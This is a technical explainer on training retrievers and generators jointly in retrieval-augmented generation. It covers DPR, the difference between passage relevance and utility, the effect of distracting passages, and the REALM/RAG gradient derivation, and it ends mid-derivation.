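# Training a Retriever and a Generator Together: When and Why It Beats a Frozen Retriever in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

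## How a retriever and a generator work together, and what can be trained

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a technique for answering questions with a language model and a searchable collection of text. The retriever is a model that scores short chunks of documents, called passages, against a query and returns the highest-scoring ones. The generator is a language model that writes the answer from the query and those passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and showed one advantage of it, that swapping the collection changes the answers without retraining. They asked their system about 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system got 70% of the 2016 leaders right with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders right with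 a 2018 copy. Accuracy fell to 12% or lower when the copy and the leaders were from different years.

Both models have adjustable parameters, so a developer has to decide which to train. The easy choice is to use an existing retriever and freeze it, which means that training does not update it. Joint training updates the retriever and the generator in the same run, based on how well the system predicts the right answer. Judging whether joint training is worth the trouble takes more than a comparison with a frozen retriever, because a jointly trained system might beat that baseline and still do no better than a system whose retriever was tuned by a method that needs less compute.

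### From question to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) introduced DPR, a retriever that Lewis and colleagues then used in their own system. One of the paper's example questions is "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which can be answered by a passage describing the actor Sala Baker as best known for playing the villain Sauron. A keyword method would have difficulty finding this passage because it uses "villain" instead of "bad guy". The standard keyword method, BM25, is a formula that scores overlapping words and needs no training.

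DPR compares vectors instead of words. A neural network called the query encoder turns the question into a list of 768 numbers. A second network, the passage encoder, has already done the same for every passage in the collection, which in this case was English Wikipedia cut into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. The stored passage vectors make up the index. The score of a passage $p$ for a question $q$ is the dot product of their vectors,

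$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p),$$

where $E_Q$ is the query encoder and $E_P$ the passage encoder. In other words, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores, where $k$ is usually somewhere between 5 and 100.

Two separate encoders cannot compare a question and a passage word by word, as a network that takes in both together can, but such a network would have to run 21 million times for each question. A passage vector does not depend on the question, so Karpukhin and colleagues could compute all of them in advance and search them with FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, at 995 questions per second. Encoding the passages took 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and building the searchable index took another 8.5 hours on one server. Any later change to the passage encoder makes the index stale,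 meaning that an earlier version of the encoder produced its vectors, and refreshing it requires at least encoding all the passages again.

The retrieved passages then go into a prompt. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025), a study from the bank Capital One, prints its prompt in full. The prompt first describes the model as a helpful general knowledge expert and instructs it to answer from the context in as few words as possible. Five passages come next, followed by the question and a space for the answer. If the right passage is among the five, the generator should write "Sauron". Lewis and colleagues instead paired the question with one passage at a time and combined the generator's predictions, giving more weight to those from passages that the retriever scored highly. The two models can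 also differ greatly in size. The retrievers in the Capital One study have 23 million and 109 million parameters, and the generators have 7 to 8 billion.

### Scores and test questions

Most experiments report exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters. This measure is strict, so "the villain Sauron" fails if the reference is "Sauron". The usual measure for the retriever alone is recall at k, which is how often, or how completely, the labelled relevant passages appear among the top k. Karpukhin and colleagues use a looser measure, top-k accuracy, which counts a question as successful if any of the k passages contains the answer.

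Exact match does not isolate the retriever's contribution. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, because the generator had learned some facts in earlier training. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that a wrong answer can come from a passage the retriever missed or from one the generator misread, and that telling these apart often takes expensive annotation.

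Four sets of questions recur in this literature:

- Natural Questions: Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, took anonymised queries to Google's search engine and had annotators mark the answers on Wikipedia pages.
- TriviaQA: Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, assembled 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts and gathered the evidence documents independently.
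- HotpotQA: Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected about 113,000 questions, most of which need two Wikipedia paragraphs, so a retriever can find half of what a question requires.
- PopQA: *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced 14,000 questions built by template from the Wikidata database, many about little-known people and things, and its scoring accepts any answer that contains the reference.

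### How an off-the-shelf retriever gets its training

A dense retriever fresh from general language training is not yet much use for search. Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR by contrastive learning, in which each question comes with one relevant passage, the positive $p^+$, and a number of irrelevant ones, the negatives $p^-_1, \dots, p^-_n$. The loss for the question is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^-_j)}}.$$

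The fraction is the probability that the retriever assigns to the positive among these passages. If the positive scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0, the fraction is about 0.67 and the loss about 0.41. If training raises the positive's score to 4 without changing the others, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. Over many questions, this moves each question's vector towards its positive and away from the negatives.

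A retriever's accuracy depends a lot on the negatives used to train it. DPR gets negatives with little extra computation by processing many questions at once and using each question's positive passage as a negative for all the others. With seven such negatives per question, the correct answer appeared in the top 20 passages for 69.1% of development questions in Natural Questions, against 63.1% when the seven came from elsewhere in the training set. Larger batches helped, and so did adding "hard" negatives, which are passages that BM25 ranks highly but that lack the answer. The best combination reached 78.0%. On the test questions, DPR scored 78.4% and BM25 scored 59.1%.

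The positive passages for Natural Questions come from human annotators. TriviaQA has no such labels that fit the collection, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer, whether or not it supported the answer. When they did the same for Natural Questions, accuracy fell by only about one point.

DPR's loss does not include a generator, whichever source the positives come from. It rewards relevance: a passage is relevant if it is about the query or contains its answer, regardless of who reads it. A RAG system needs utility, which is how much a passage improves a given generator's answer compared with answering without it. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace a version of this distinction to the information scientist William Cooper in 1971. They argue that relevance became the training target for decades largely because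 annotators can judge whether a text is on topic, whereas its usefulness to a person depends on circumstances that nobody records. This obstacle mostly disappears when the reader is a language model, since one can run the generator with and without a passage and compare the answers.

### Five arrangements

A developer who wants to go beyond the off-the-shelf retriever, or who wants to leave it alone and work on the generator, has these options:

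| Arrangement | Retriever | Generator | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both frozen | Frozen | Frozen | None |
| Generator tuned only | Frozen | Updated | Right answers, given the retrieved passages |
| Retriever tuned to a frozen generator | Updated | Frozen | Generator feedback, such as the probability of the right answer given a passage |
| Both tuned separately | Updated | Updated | Relevance labels or generator feedback for the retriever, right answers for the generator, in independent runs |
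| Both trained jointly | Updated | Updated | Right answers for both, in the same run |

Retrieval can help a good deal even when both the retriever and the generator are frozen. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, adding a single paragraph from Contriever, a ready-made dense retriever, raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on PopQA by 7 points, though the added text sometimes misled large models on questions about popular entities. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cites RETRO, a language model trained to use text from a frozen retriever, as an example of tuning only the generator. Tuning only the retriever suits people who use their generator through a paid API and cannot change its weights. DPR is an example of separate training, since Karpukhin and colleagues trained the model that extracts the answers in its own run.

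Surveys classify training differently. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into independent, sequential and joint training, and *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024) describes sequential training as freezing one model while training the other, in either order. Lawton and colleagues test a version they call two-phase training, which tunes the generator with the retriever frozen, then the retriever with the generator frozen. This corresponds to two rows of the table, run one after the other. It is a useful control for joint training because it uses the right answer to train both models, but never at the same time.

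### What "end-to-end" covers

Researchers often call joint training "end-to-end", but the term has other meanings. Karpukhin and colleagues use it for a question answering system and mean only that the system runs from question to answer. Lewis and colleagues train the retriever and generator together and call the result end-to-end, but they update only the query encoder and the generator. They keep DPR's passage encoder and index fixed because re-encoding 21 million passages during training takes a lot of computation and they did not find it necessary for strong results. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, two other well-known joint systems, REALM and Atlas, refresh the index during training.

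More recent work is no stricter. *CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compresses each document into a few vectors that serve both for search and as the generator's input. It then trains the query side and the generator on one loss, while the compressor that produces the document vectors stays frozen. The paper calls the query side a retriever in some places and a reranker in others. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026), the component trained alongside the generator is a reranker, which reorders passages after a retriever has found them. *The Virtuous Cycle* (Wei, Xu and Yang, 2026) counts some methods as end-to-end optimisation even though the generator's error may never pass back through the retrieval step.

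When the passage encoder is frozen, training can only move the question's vector closer to some passages and further from others. If a useful passage and a useless one have nearly the same vector, the query encoder can do little to separate them. A disappointing result from such a system is therefore weak evidence against joint training that also updates the passage encoder.

### The argument for joint training

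Wei and colleagues and He and colleagues make much the same argument. The retriever is trained to maximise similarity to the query and the generator to maximise the likelihood of the text, but the retriever gets no feedback on which passages helped the generator. This hypothesis has three testable parts. The first is that relevance and utility differ often enough that a retriever trained on relevance returns passages that do not help. The second is that training the retriever on generator feedback can close this gap, so that it finds passages that lead to better answers. The third is that updating both models works better than updating only one, presumably because the generator adapts to the passages it receives while the retriever adapts to the generator.

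If the first two parts of the hypothesis hold but the last fails, it would make sense to tune the retriever to a frozen generator, or to tune the two models separately, and avoid the considerable complications of joint training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the need to refresh the index, a sparse training signal (only the top k passages contribute to it), and instability unless the retriever is carefully trained beforehand. Joint training may also bring diminishing returns. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* suggests that a generator trained jointly with a reranker may learn to perform well even on poor rankings, which would put less pressure on the reranker to improve.

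Karpukhin and colleagues compared joint and separate training on Natural Questions in an early test. The joint system reached 39.8% exact match, while the main reported score for separate training was 41.5%. In the main text they conclude that separate training did better, but in an appendix they report that both systems scored 39.8% on the development questions, so the result looks more like a tie. The joint training was also limited, because the passage encoder stayed fixed. The query encoder started from a DPR model already trained on the same dataset, which may have left it little room to improve.

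## Relevant passages that do not help: measurements on four language models

One can test the first part of the argument for joint training, that relevance and utility often differ, without training anything. Let $A_G(q,p)$ be 1 if generator $G$ answers question $q$ correctly with passage $p$ in its prompt and 0 if it does not, and let $\varnothing$ stand for no passage. The utility of the passage is

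$$U_G(q,p) = A_G(q,p) - A_G(q,\varnothing).$$

A passage's utility is 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The average utility over many questions is accuracy with the passages minus accuracy without them.

A relevant passage can fail to help because the generator already answers correctly without it. Asked for the capital of Australia, it writes "Canberra" with or without an encyclopedia entry on the city, so the utility is 0. The utility is also 0 when the generator answers wrongly without the passage and cannot use it to correct the answer. Asked when a certain bridge opened, and given the passage "work began in 1931 and the first trains crossed three years later", it may answer 1931, which is still wrong. A relevant passage can also distract the generator from a correct answer. A generator that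 correctly names Mary Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein* might change its answer to Percy Shelley when given a passage stating that her novel first appeared anonymously, with a preface by Percy. The utility is then −1.

### The design and the main scores

*LLM-Specific Utility* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the utility of passages for four generators: Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A ready-made dense retriever, BGE-M3, supplied 20 passages per question. The generators ran at temperature 0, so the same prompt produced the same answer. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, so the scores are not comparable with exact-match scores.

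They labelled a passage useful to a model only if its utility was 1, so no passage can count as useful on a question the model answers correctly without passages. They also tested passages one at a time, so a passage with half the information needed to answer a two-step question may not be labelled useful. Testing passages separately misses what Zhang and colleagues' tutorial *Beyond Relevance* calls context-dependent utility, where a passage's value depends on the others in the prompt.

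For this reason, the comparison with human-chosen passages uses only datasets of one-step questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO-FQA. MS MARCO-FQA is a set of 3,199 factual queries from Bing's search logs, with sentence-long reference answers that Qwen3-32B shortened. The experiments on whether models can judge utility for themselves, and on whether one model's passages suit another, also use HotpotQA and 2WikiQA, which contain multi-step questions, and FEVER, which contains claims to check against Wikipedia.

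These are the accuracies on Natural Questions, in per cent:

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Top 20 retrieved | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Top 20 plus human-chosen | 61.2 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Human-chosen only | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| Useful ones among the top 20 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 78.4 |
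| Useful ones among the human-chosen | 77.0 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 79.2 |
| Useful ones from both pools | 80.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |

Retrieval raises Llama's accuracy by 22 points overall, but it also causes Llama to miss some questions it had got right alone. With the top 20 passages, Llama correctly answered 42.6% of the questions it had got wrong alone, but only 85.4% of those it had got right. Over all questions, it gained about 27 points and lost about 5.

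In the two rows with human-chosen passages, Llama scores 70.5% with these passages alone and 61.2% when the top 20 retrieved passages are added. The human-chosen passages are in the prompt both times, so the added text must cause the drop. Some of the drop may be an artefact of scoring, since a retrieved passage can support a defensible answer that differs from the reference. The same addition lowered Llama's score by only about one point on TriviaQA but by 19 points on MS MARCO-FQA.

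### Why half of the human-chosen passages do not count as useful

On Natural Questions and MS MARCO-FQA, only about half of the human-chosen passages were useful to a given model, on average. Much of this shortfall comes from the definition of utility, under which a passage cannot count as useful if the model can answer the question without it. The four models answer between 25% and 36% of Natural Questions without any passage. If annotators chose roughly as many passages for these questions as for the others, prior knowledge explains more than half of the shortfall on this dataset. On TriviaQA, Llama answers 75.5% of questions without a passage, so at most a quarter of the questions can have a passage that is useful to it.

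The scores in the table roughly divide the Natural Questions results for Llama into three groups. Llama answers 36% of the questions without any passages. With only the useful human-chosen passages it reaches 77%, so a human-chosen passage supplied the missing answer on another 41%. On the remaining 23% none did, either because Llama could not use the passage or because the passage or the reference answer was poor. When Llama gets all the human-chosen passages on every question, its score falls from 77.0% to 70.5%. This drop measures the harm relevant passages do when they are not needed or interfere with each other.

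A better retriever has little to gain from avoiding passages that repeat what the generator knows, because they are mostly harmless and an ordinary retriever returns k passages whether or not the generator needs any. It could help more with the 23%, provided that the collection contains another passage that the generator can use. Such passages seem to exist. When Zhang and colleagues inspected passages that were useful to a model but that annotators had not chosen, most did help to answer the question, and the annotators may never have seen them.

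To explain why a model fails to use some human-chosen passages, Zhang and colleagues looked at perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big),$$

so a text that the model predicts well has a low value. Human-chosen passages that were useful to a model had lower perplexity for that model than those that were not, most clearly on Natural Questions. The same was true of the question and passage taken together. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models get more out of text they find easy to read.

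This explanation is plausible, and one possible confound strengthens the case for it. The unhelpful passages include those on facts the model had already learned, which should have lower perplexity and so weaken the correlation. Still, the finding is only a correlation. A table cut off in the middle would be hard to predict and also hard to answer from, for reasons that have little to do with the particular model. A more convincing test would reword passages to lower their perplexity without changing the facts, then check whether the answers improve.

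### How much of the advantage comes from the labels

Zhang and colleagues used the same reference answers to pick the useful passages and to score the results. This weakens what looks like the strongest evidence that a retriever should aim for utility, the rise from 70.5% with human-chosen passages to 80.3% with useful ones. If a question has exactly one useful passage, the scoring run essentially repeats the labelling run, and at temperature 0 it should give the same right answer. If the model is right without passages, the question has no useful passages, so the model answers without any and is right again. The procedure therefore comes close to picking the better outcome for each question after checking the reference answers.

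The combined pool scores highest partly because a larger pool is more likely to contain a passage that happens to produce the right answer. Zhang and colleagues rightly present the figures as an upper bound on what selecting passages could achieve.

They also ran a test without the answer key. Each model drafted an answer from the top 20 passages and then, with the draft in view, picked the passages that were both useful and new to it. Llama scored 59.0% on Natural Questions with its own selection, compared with 58.1% with all 20 passages and 76.2% with the passages labelled useful. Qwen3-8B went from 58.4% with all 20 passages to 58.6% with its own selection. Nearly all of the apparent advantage disappears when the model has to judge utility for itself. The models tended to select too many passages, and they often kept some when none was useful. A retriever trained on generator feedback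 falls between these two cases, because it learns from reference answers during training but doesn't have them for new questions.

Zhang and colleagues also compared signals that could be used as feedback. They ranked the 20 passages by each signal and scored the rankings against the utility labels using nDCG, which is highest when the best passages come first. For Llama on Natural Questions, the retriever's own order scored 52.7. Ranking by how probable each passage made the draft answer scored 62.7, and ranking by attention, the weight the model gives each passage while it writes, scored 29.0. The probability of an answer is therefore a much better guide to utility than attention, at least in this setting.

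### Swapping useful passages between models

If utility depends on the generator, passages that are useful to one model should be less useful to another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving each model the passages labelled useful to the others. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions for three of the models, with useful passages taken from the top 20. The last row repeats the accuracy, without passages, of the model that supplied the labels.

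| Model answering | Llama 3.1-8B's passages | Qwen3-8B's passages | Qwen3-14B's passages | Qwen3-32B's passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 76.2 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.0 | 74.6 | 60.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.9 | 66.8 | 76.8 | 65.2 |
| *Supplier's accuracy alone* | *36.2* | *24.7* | *30.4* | *34.5* |

Each model does best with its own useful passages and loses 10 to 20 points when given another model's. Qwen3-8B does worse with the passages useful to Llama (55.0%) than with the unfiltered top 20 (58.4%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that useful passages do not transfer between models, and that models of the same family have more similar needs.

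Empty passage sets may explain part of this. When Llama can already answer a question without passages, no passage counts as useful to it, so its set is empty. If Qwen3-8B can't answer that question unaided, it stays wrong when given Llama's empty set, even though a good passage may have been among the 20. Zhang and colleagues leave out questions with empty sets when they score how well models judge utility, but they don't describe doing so for the swaps. They probably kept those questions in, because each model's score with its own useful passages matches its score over all questions. If they had counted only questions with at least one useful passage, that score should be close to 100%.

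Llama alone answers 36.2% of Natural Questions correctly and Qwen3-8B alone answers 24.7%, so Llama is right and Qwen3-8B is wrong on at least 11.5% of the questions. Qwen3-8B loses 19.6 points in total when it uses Llama's passages, and empty sets could account for more than half of that loss. On TriviaQA, the corresponding minimum is 16.3% of questions and the loss is 21.0 points.

The order of the columns also fits this account. In each row, excluding the model's own passages, accuracy is lower when the passages come from a model that is more accurate on its own. The other models do best with passages from Qwen3-8B, which has the lowest accuracy on its own, and worst with passages from Llama, which has the highest. Model family probably matters too, since Qwen3-14B does 4 points better with Qwen3-32B's passages than with Llama's, although Qwen3-32B and Llama are almost equally accurate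 on their own. But this could be because Qwen models have learned the same facts, not because they process passages in the same way.

The best evidence for model-specific utility comes from MS MARCO-FQA, where swapping lowers Llama's score by 10 points and Qwen3-8B's by 15. The empty-set explanation can account for less of the loss here, because Llama and Qwen3-8B answer only 19% and 17% of the questions alone, and presumably many of the same ones. Some of the loss may still be chance, because each label rests on a single answer. A passage that gives both models a slightly better than even chance of success can easily be labelled useful for one and useless for the other. Limiting the swaps to questions that both models fail alone, and labelling passages from several sampled answers, would separate model-specific utility from the empty-set explanation and chance.

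The swaps give quite different results when the models choose passages without the answer key: stronger selectors mostly helped weaker models. Llama scored 59.0% on Natural Questions with its own choices and 60.2% with Qwen3-14B's. On 2WikiQA it scored 36.4% with its own choices and 41.3% with Qwen3-32B's. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B, which did best on Natural Questions with its own selection. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that current selection methods capture only general utility and miss the part specific to a model. It is also possible that most of the utility recognisable without the answer is general. In that case a retriever tuned to one generator should serve others reasonably well, and there would be less reason to train the two together.

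### Relevance still pays on average

A relevant passage may fail on a particular question and relevance may still be a good target overall. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, examined the relationship using passages that human assessors had judged for relevance to the topic. Their generator was Llama-3-8B, and they defined utility as the relative gain

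$$U = \frac{P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}}{P_{\text{without}}},$$

where $P$ is the quality of the answer with or without the retrieved passages. They had no reference answers, so they measured quality by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts through word vectors, and took the similarity between the answer and the closest relevant passage.

Across 97 queries with thorough relevance judgements, a query's nDCG had a small positive correlation with its utility. The correlation shrank as the number of passages grew, even though average utility tended to increase. Some queries had highly relevant passages and little gain, but Tian and colleagues found no evidence of large gains from passages of low relevance. Relevance therefore looks close to necessary for a passage to help, but not sufficient. If so, training a retriever for utility would largely mean teaching it to choose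 better among relevant passages. Similarly, for R3, a method for training retrievers for RAG, success at finding passages that contain the answer does not always match accuracy in answering.

Better retrieval can clearly improve answers even when the correlation across individual queries is weak. On a separate set of 6,980 queries, five passages from BM25 improved the answers by 6.2% on average. When MonoT5, a neural reranker, chose the five from BM25's top 100, the improvement was 9.4%. On the 97 queries, contexts containing only relevant passages improved the answers by 10% to 16%, while the effect of contexts containing only irrelevant passages ranged from a 4% loss to a 1% gain. In many of the comparisons, MonoT5's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the relevant-only contexts, which suggests that increasing relevance has diminishing returns.

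The scoring method probably favours relevance somewhat, because a generator that copies from a relevant passage will produce text similar to a relevant passage, whether or not it answers the question well. But the correlation may also look weaker than it is, since a good ranker leaves little variation in relevance between queries.

### Distracting passages

The passages that do most harm are often not relevant ones. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues divided irrelevant passages into random ones, which did not reduce the quality of answers, and distracting ones, which are related to the question but do not contain the answer, and which did. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this division into a scale. They prompt a generator with a question and a single irrelevant passage, and instruct it to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage does not contain the answer.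 The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

One of their questions is when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The relevant passage gives April 2005. According to a distracting passage, episodes dubbed by another company, Funimation, aired on the same channel from 29 September 2007. This passage had the maximum distracting effect, 1, on all seven generators they tested. With both passages in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B answered September 2007.

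Amiraz and colleagues paired the relevant passage for each Natural Questions query with one irrelevant passage. A weakly distracting passage (an effect below 0.2) lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 80.6% to 80.1%, and a strongly distracting one (above 0.8) lowered it to 73.9%. Across the seven generators, strong distractors reduced accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, lost about 6. This test is fairer than scoring models on passages labelled useful, because the labels depend on whether the model abstains when given only the irrelevant passage, and the reference answer is used only to rule out relevant passages.

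When retrieval improves, the irrelevant passages it returns are more distracting. Those near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and adding a reranker increased the effect in the top positions. A stronger retriever can still improve answers overall because it returns fewer irrelevant passages, but those it does return are the most easily mistaken for relevant ones. Training on relevance labels does not directly address this. DPR's loss, for example, does not distinguish between a negative that would mislead the generator and one that would not affect its answer.

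Generator feedback could supply that distinction, and it does not have to come from the generator that will eventually use the retriever. Amiraz and colleagues found high correlations between the distracting effects measured with different generators, and argue that distraction is largely a property of the passage. Some passages are exceptions. For the question of when the first airbag was put in a car, a passage about patents from the early 1950s had a distracting effect of 0.95 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.00 on Qwen-2.5-7B. But if the correlations hold more widely, a retriever that learns to avoid distractors for one generator will avoid most of them for another.

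Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, estimated how much an ideal retriever could gain from this knowledge. They retrieved 25 passages for each question and compared two ways of choosing five, both with perfect knowledge of which passages were relevant. One put relevant passages first and otherwise followed the retriever's scores. The other preferred relevant passages that made the generator likely to answer, and filled any remaining places with the least distracting irrelevant ones. They instructed the generators to abstain if the passages did not contain the answer.

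Averaged over five datasets, choosing passages by utility raised the share of correct answers by only 0.7 to 1.8 points across six generators, much less than the 10-point gap between human-chosen and useful passages for Llama on Natural Questions. The designs differ in several ways, mainly in that Trappolini and colleagues did not select passages by whether the model's answer was right. In their study, choosing by utility also cut wrong answers roughly in half, from 10.6% to 4.9% for Llama 3.1-8B, mostly because the generators abstained more often. This suggests that once a retriever finds the relevant passages, choosing among them by utility prevents errors more than it adds correct answers.

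Newer experiments confirm that distractors can reduce accuracy, and show that the size of the effect depends on the amount of text. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. With 128,000 tokens of otherwise easy filler, accuracy was 87.0% without hard distractors, 72.5% when they made up a tenth of the filler and 62.5% when they made up four-fifths. With 4,000 tokens, which is closer to the length of a prompt with 20 short passages, the figures were 89.0%, 89.5% and 84.0%. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), altering one document so that it conflicted with the answer lowered a model's accuracy on medical questions from 35.1% to 22.8%. More reasoning does not necessarily help. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought and answered less accurately when the distractors were more similar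 to the question.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports the most pessimistic figures. Given a passage that contained the answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed alone, and it failed 42% of those it had answered correctly alone. Strict exact-match scoring and heavily compressed model weights explain some of this. A bigger problem is that the study counted any passage containing the answer string, in a collection of about 2% of Wikipedia. Such a passage existed for 76% of the questions, but the dense retriever placed one in its top 20 for only 23%. Many of the matches were probably accidental, such as a page that mentions the right year in another context. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B human-chosen passages, it answered at least 56% of the questions it had failed alone. Pandey's results are better evidence that models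 get distracted than that they can't use relevant passages.

Developers can also reduce distraction by training the generator. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. They compared training on ordinary retrieved passages with training on a mixture that included the most distracting passages they could find or generate. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 67.6% with ordinary passages and 74.5% with the mixture. Most of the gain came from prompts that contained no relevant passage, where accuracy rose from 36.9% to 54.1% because the model relied more on knowledge stored in its weights. The larger Llama 3.1-8B gained less, rising from 78.7% to 82.0%. These experiments did not update a retriever. When a jointly trained system beats one with a frozen retriever, part of its lead may therefore come from a generator that has learned to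 ignore distractors, which training the generator alone could also achieve.

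## REALM and RAG: how an error in the answer corrects the retriever

Most joint training descends from two 2020 systems, REALM and RAG. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a retriever and a language model together to predict words hidden in ordinary text. Three months later, Lewis and colleagues used nearly the same objective for RAG, whose generator can write any text. Both systems infer the right passage from how well the generator predicts the answer with each candidate, so nobody has to label the passage that answers a question.

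REALM learns most of this during pre-training, before it sees any questions. In one example from the paper, the text is "the ___ at the top of the pyramid" and the missing word is "pyramidion". A passage explaining that the pyramidion on top saves material higher up makes the word much easier to predict, so training should raise that passage's score. REALM's generator is limited to filling in missing words during pre-training and, after further training on questions (fine-tuning), picking out a stretch of a passage as the answer.

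### The joint objective

Let $x$ be the query, $y$ the right answer and $d$ a passage. Both systems maximise the probability of the right answer,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, d).$$

$P(d \mid x)$ is the retrieval probability of the passage, and $P(y \mid x, d)$ is the answer's likelihood, meaning the probability that the generator produces the right answer when it reads that passage. The retrieval probability comes from the retriever's scores,

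$$P(d \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_d}}{\sum_{d'} e^{s_{d'}}}, \qquad s_d = E_Q(x)^{\top} E_P(d).$$

Joint training is possible because the retriever's scores appear in the training objective. Picking the top $k$ passages gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow, because a slightly higher score usually leaves the selection unchanged. When each passage's prediction is weighted by its retrieval probability, the result changes smoothly with every score. A system that puts all its passages into one prompt loses this property and needs a substitute. CLaRa makes a hard selection when the system runs but computes the gradient as if it had used a weighted average.

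The sum covers the whole collection, which has 13 million passages for REALM and 21 million for RAG. Running the generator on all of them is infeasible, so both systems keep only the $k$ passages with the highest retrieval probability. REALM uses eight candidates in pre-training, and RAG uses five or ten. A passage outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the sum, even if it would have been useful. Its score changes only as a side effect of updates to the encoders.

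Lewis and colleagues tested two versions of the objective. RAG-Sequence assumes that one passage is responsible for the whole answer, whose tokens are $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

$$P_{\text{Seq}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid x, d, y_{<i}).$$

RAG-Token averages over the passages again at every token, so that different passages can supply different parts:

$$P_{\text{Tok}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\, P(y_i \mid x, d, y_{<i}).$$

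Suppose two passages each have a retrieval probability of 0.5 and the answer has two tokens. One passage gives the tokens likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence assigns the answer a probability of 0.09, because neither passage supports both tokens. RAG-Token assigns it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the experiments, RAG-Token was better at writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two facts, and RAG-Sequence was slightly better on Natural Questions.

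### The gradient for a passage's score

Training changes each score in the direction that increases $\log P(y \mid x)$. The retrieval probabilities add up to 1, so raising one passage's score takes probability from all the others:

$$\frac{\partial P(d' \mid x)}{\partial s_d} = P(d' \mid x)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[d' = d] - P(d \mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[d'=d]$ is 1 if the two passages are the same and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the objective gives

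$$\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial s_d} = P(d \mid x)\,\big(P(y \mid x, d) - P(y \mid x)\big).$$

Dividing by $P(y \mid x)$ gives the derivative of the logarithm:

$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial s_d} = \frac{P(d \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, d)}{P(y \mid x)} - P(d \mid x) = P(d \mid x, y) - P(d \mid x).$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals $P(d \mid x, y)$, the posterior probability that $d$ was the passage needed, given the right answer. The gradient for a passage's score is therefore its posterior minus its current retrieval probability. It is positive when the passage makes the right answer more likely than the retrieved passages do on average, weighted by retrieval probability.

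The same posterior appears in the generator's gradient. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters, then

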